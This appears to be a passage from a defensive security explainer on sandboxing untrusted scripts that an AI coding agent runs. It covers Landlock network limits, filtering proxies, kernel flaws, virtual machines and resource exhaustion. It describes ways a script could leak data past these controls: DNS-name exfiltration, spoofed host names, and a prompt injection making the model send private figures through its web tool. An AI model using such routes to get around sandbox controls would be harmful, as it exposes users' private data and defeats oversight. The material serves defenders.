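Landlock can also block connections if a launcher puts network rights under its control and adds no rules allowing them. It has covered TCP since version 4, but UDP only since version 10. On a kernel that supports only Landlock versions 4 through 9, a script can still use UDP to look up domain names, and it can send data out by putting it in those names.

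Landlock's TCP rules also don't cover related protocols such as SCTP and Multipath TCP. Early versions restricted these by accident, and Salaün lists the exemption as a correction because it stopped the rules from breaking programs that use them. But untrusted code could use these protocols to avoid the TCP rules. A new network namespace prevents this by giving the process its own separate network, with no connection to the outside over any protocol.

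#### Allowing a few destinations

Some scripts need the network, for example to download exchange rates. Landlock is poorly suited to controlling this access because its network rules can restrict ports but not hosts. A rule that permits TCP port 443 allows secure connections to nearly every website, including one that an attacker runs.

Claude Code therefore sends traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows or refuses each connection by its host name. This is a large improvement on filtering by port number, but Anthropic describes two weaknesses. A broad domain such as `github.com` serves many people, so the script may be able to upload data to an account that isn't Ana's. The proxy also relies on the host name the script supplies and can't inspect encrypted traffic, so the script may be able to supply a permitted name and reach a different host.

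A proxy that decrypts traffic can check the actual request. Sandlock's proxy can limit a script to certain methods and addresses, for example by letting it read one page but not upload anything. For encrypted sites, the script has to trust a certificate from the sandbox, and some programs reject that certificate. The proxy is also sensitive, because it handles passwords and private data unencrypted. Sandlock looks up each permitted host name once, at the start, and keeps the result. Wang and Zheng explain that this stops an attacker from later pointing a permitted name at another machine.

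Credentials need their own limits. If Ana gives the script a token that can write to all her online projects, the script can publish the sales figures through a site she has allowed. In an example from Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, an agent investigating a payment failure gets much narrower access. It may run one log-reading tool with one fixed query. nono blocks the tool from starting with a different query, and a proxy separately blocks requests to other parts of the log service. The agent never receives the real token. This works well for a known query, but an agent that has to explore the logs would need a broader policy.

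#### Separating the download from the data

Many scripts need the network only to install packages. Ana can install the packages in a sandbox that has network access but not the sales figures, then run the script in another that has the sales figures but no network access. A malicious package can still run in both, but it has no private data to send from the first and no direct way to send data from the second.

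*CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a system that ran code files in up to 288 parallel sandboxes on 12 machines. During setup, the sandbox could contact only listed package registries, through a proxy. bubblewrap made the host's files read-only and kept all writes in memory, so the downloaded packages remained available for the main run without changing the host. The sandbox also hid sensitive folders such as `/root`. That deny list may be enough on dedicated machines, but Ana's laptop has private files in too many places, so an allow list is safer there.

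#### The agent's own connection

Blocking the script's network access leaves the agent's own access in place. If the script prints the sales figures, the agent runtime normally returns them to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. The agent may also have a web tool, and a prompt injection could make the model put the figures into a request. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list of permitted domains doesn't apply to the built-in tool for fetching web pages.

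Ana can have the launcher return only a short result, such as whether the plot succeeded. But a model needs more detail to correct errors, and an error message can contain private data. For sensitive files, she should also remove web tools from the session or require approval for each use. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with outgoing network access can leak the data the agent can read.

### Flaws in the kernel

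The kernel enforces the file rules, but it is also a large program that the script can attack. Each system call runs kernel code on input the script chooses. If a bug lets the script change the kernel's memory, the script may be able to remove its own restrictions or gain administrator rights. Even correct file rules don't help then, because the attacker controls the kernel that enforces them.

Installing updates promptly fixes known flaws. A seccomp filter can also reduce the number of system calls available to an attacker, though Sandlock uses one mainly to block calls that Landlock can't restrict. Python needs many system calls for ordinary work, so a filter can't block every call that might contain a bug.

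Root's privileges inside a user namespace expose more of the kernel's code to attack. Salaün recommends using version 12's limits on namespaces and on root's privileges together, because either limit alone still leaves extra kernel code exposed. Until Linux 7.4 is available, a seccomp filter can block new namespaces after the launcher has finished its setup.

Stronger protection requires a separate kernel between the script and Ana's files. Anthropic explains that a container has its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw that defeats Landlock may defeat the container too.

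gVisor is a program that does much of a kernel's work for a sandboxed process. It receives the script's system calls and handles most of them itself, making a narrower set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker then usually has to find a flaw in gVisor first and another in the host. The cost is that some system calls are slower or behave differently, which affects build tools in particular.

A virtual machine runs the script on its own complete kernel, called the guest kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the guest kernel can take over the virtual machine, but needs another flaw, in the software or hardware that separates it from the host, to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few simulated devices, so it starts faster and has less code to attack.

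Wang and Zheng give approximate startup times for the main choices:

| Sandbox | Startup | Kernel that handles the script's system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | the host's |
| bubblewrap or Firejail, a similar tool | 30 ms | the host's |
| Firecracker, a microVM | 100 ms | its own |
| gVisor | 200 ms | mostly gVisor |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | the host's |

The paper describes startup tests only for Sandlock and Docker, so the other figures are rough guides. Taking a tenth of a second to start a separate kernel matters little for a script that runs for a minute, but it matters more for an agent that runs dozens of short commands a minute. Virtual machines also need more memory and hardware support. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when hostile code from different customers shares a machine. For Ana's own plotting script, file rules on an updated kernel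 are a reasonable minimum, but code from a stranger justifies a virtual machine.

### Path rules inside a virtual machine

A virtual machine doesn't by itself restrict which of its contents the script can use. If Ana shares her whole home directory with it, the script can read the SSH key without attacking anything. If she runs the agent in the same virtual machine, the script may also be able to read the agent's API key and conversation history.

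Path rules inside the virtual machine can separate the script from the agent and from other tasks. In Kubernetes' example, the container or virtual machine protects the host and neighbouring workloads, while nono limits which files, credentials and network services each process inside can use. An attacker gets only what the path rules allow unless they find a flaw in the guest kernel. Such a flaw may let them defeat nono, but they would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the host.

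Landlock then depends on the guest's kernel, not the host's, so Ana has to check its version inside the guest. A Docker container on Linux uses the host's kernel, but on macOS and Windows it uses the kernel of Docker Desktop's virtual machine. gVisor didn't support Landlock when Kubernetes published the example, though nono's developers were working with gVisor's to add support. Without it, the launcher can run each script in a separate gVisor sandbox and mount only the folders that script needs.

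### Side channels and exhausted resources

Side channels exist partly because programs on one computer share parts of the processor. A script may be able to learn something about another program's data by measuring small delays. Path rules don't prevent this because the script opens no file. Processor and kernel updates reduce known leaks. A virtual machine helps only partly, because it may share a processor with the program the script is observing. The most sensitive work needs a separate computer. Blocking the network also helps, since an attacker still has to get the stolen data out.

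Untrusted code can also use up the computer's resources, often by accident. A script allowed to write to `/work/out` may fill the disk, because Landlock doesn't limit how much a script can write. The script may also start thousands of processes or use all the memory. The 60-second timeout in Ana's launcher stops an endless loop, but a script can use all the memory in much less time.

Linux control groups, or cgroups, can limit the total memory, processor time and number of processes that a group of programs uses. Sandlock doesn't use them because it is meant to work without special setup. Its supervisor counts the memory that programs request through certain system calls. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for programs with bugs. Because some memory growth bypasses the count, they recommend cgroups against code that deliberately tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

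Disk space needs its own limit. Sandlock's optional BranchFS file system can cap the space for captured writes, and a script that reaches the cap gets an ordinary "no space left" error. Keeping all writes in memory, as CodeAlchemy did, protects the disk but uses up memory, so it also needs a size limit. A virtual machine with fixed amounts of memory and disk space contains most accidents, although the script can still make everything else in that machine unusable.

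The table below covers a confined process under complete Landlock rules for files and sockets, on an updated kernel with version 9 or later and no other protection:

| Attack | Result | Further defence |
|---|---|---|
| opening a forbidden file by its path | stopped | none needed |
| reaching a forbidden file through `..`, a symbolic link or a rename | stopped | none needed |
| using native code or a child process to open a forbidden file | stopped | none needed |
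| leaving a link that an unconfined program follows | partly stopped | refuse links when collecting output |
| asking a local service to act | partly stopped | permit few services, and restrict network ports |
| getting a supervisor to open the wrong file | partly stopped | check the opened file, and restrict the supervisor |
| writing a file that another program later runs or trusts | partly stopped | separate output, review, and a sandbox for the later program |
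| changing the permission bits or dates of Ana's files | not addressed | a separate user account |
| using secrets already in memory or in open files | not addressed | a new process with few inherited descriptors and variables |
| sending out data the script may read | not addressed | network limits and narrow credentials |
| exploiting a kernel flaw | not addressed | updates, a seccomp filter, and gVisor or a virtual machine |
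| learning data through side channels | not addressed | updates and separate hardware |
| exhausting memory, disk space or processor time | not addressed | cgroups, disk quotas and timeouts |
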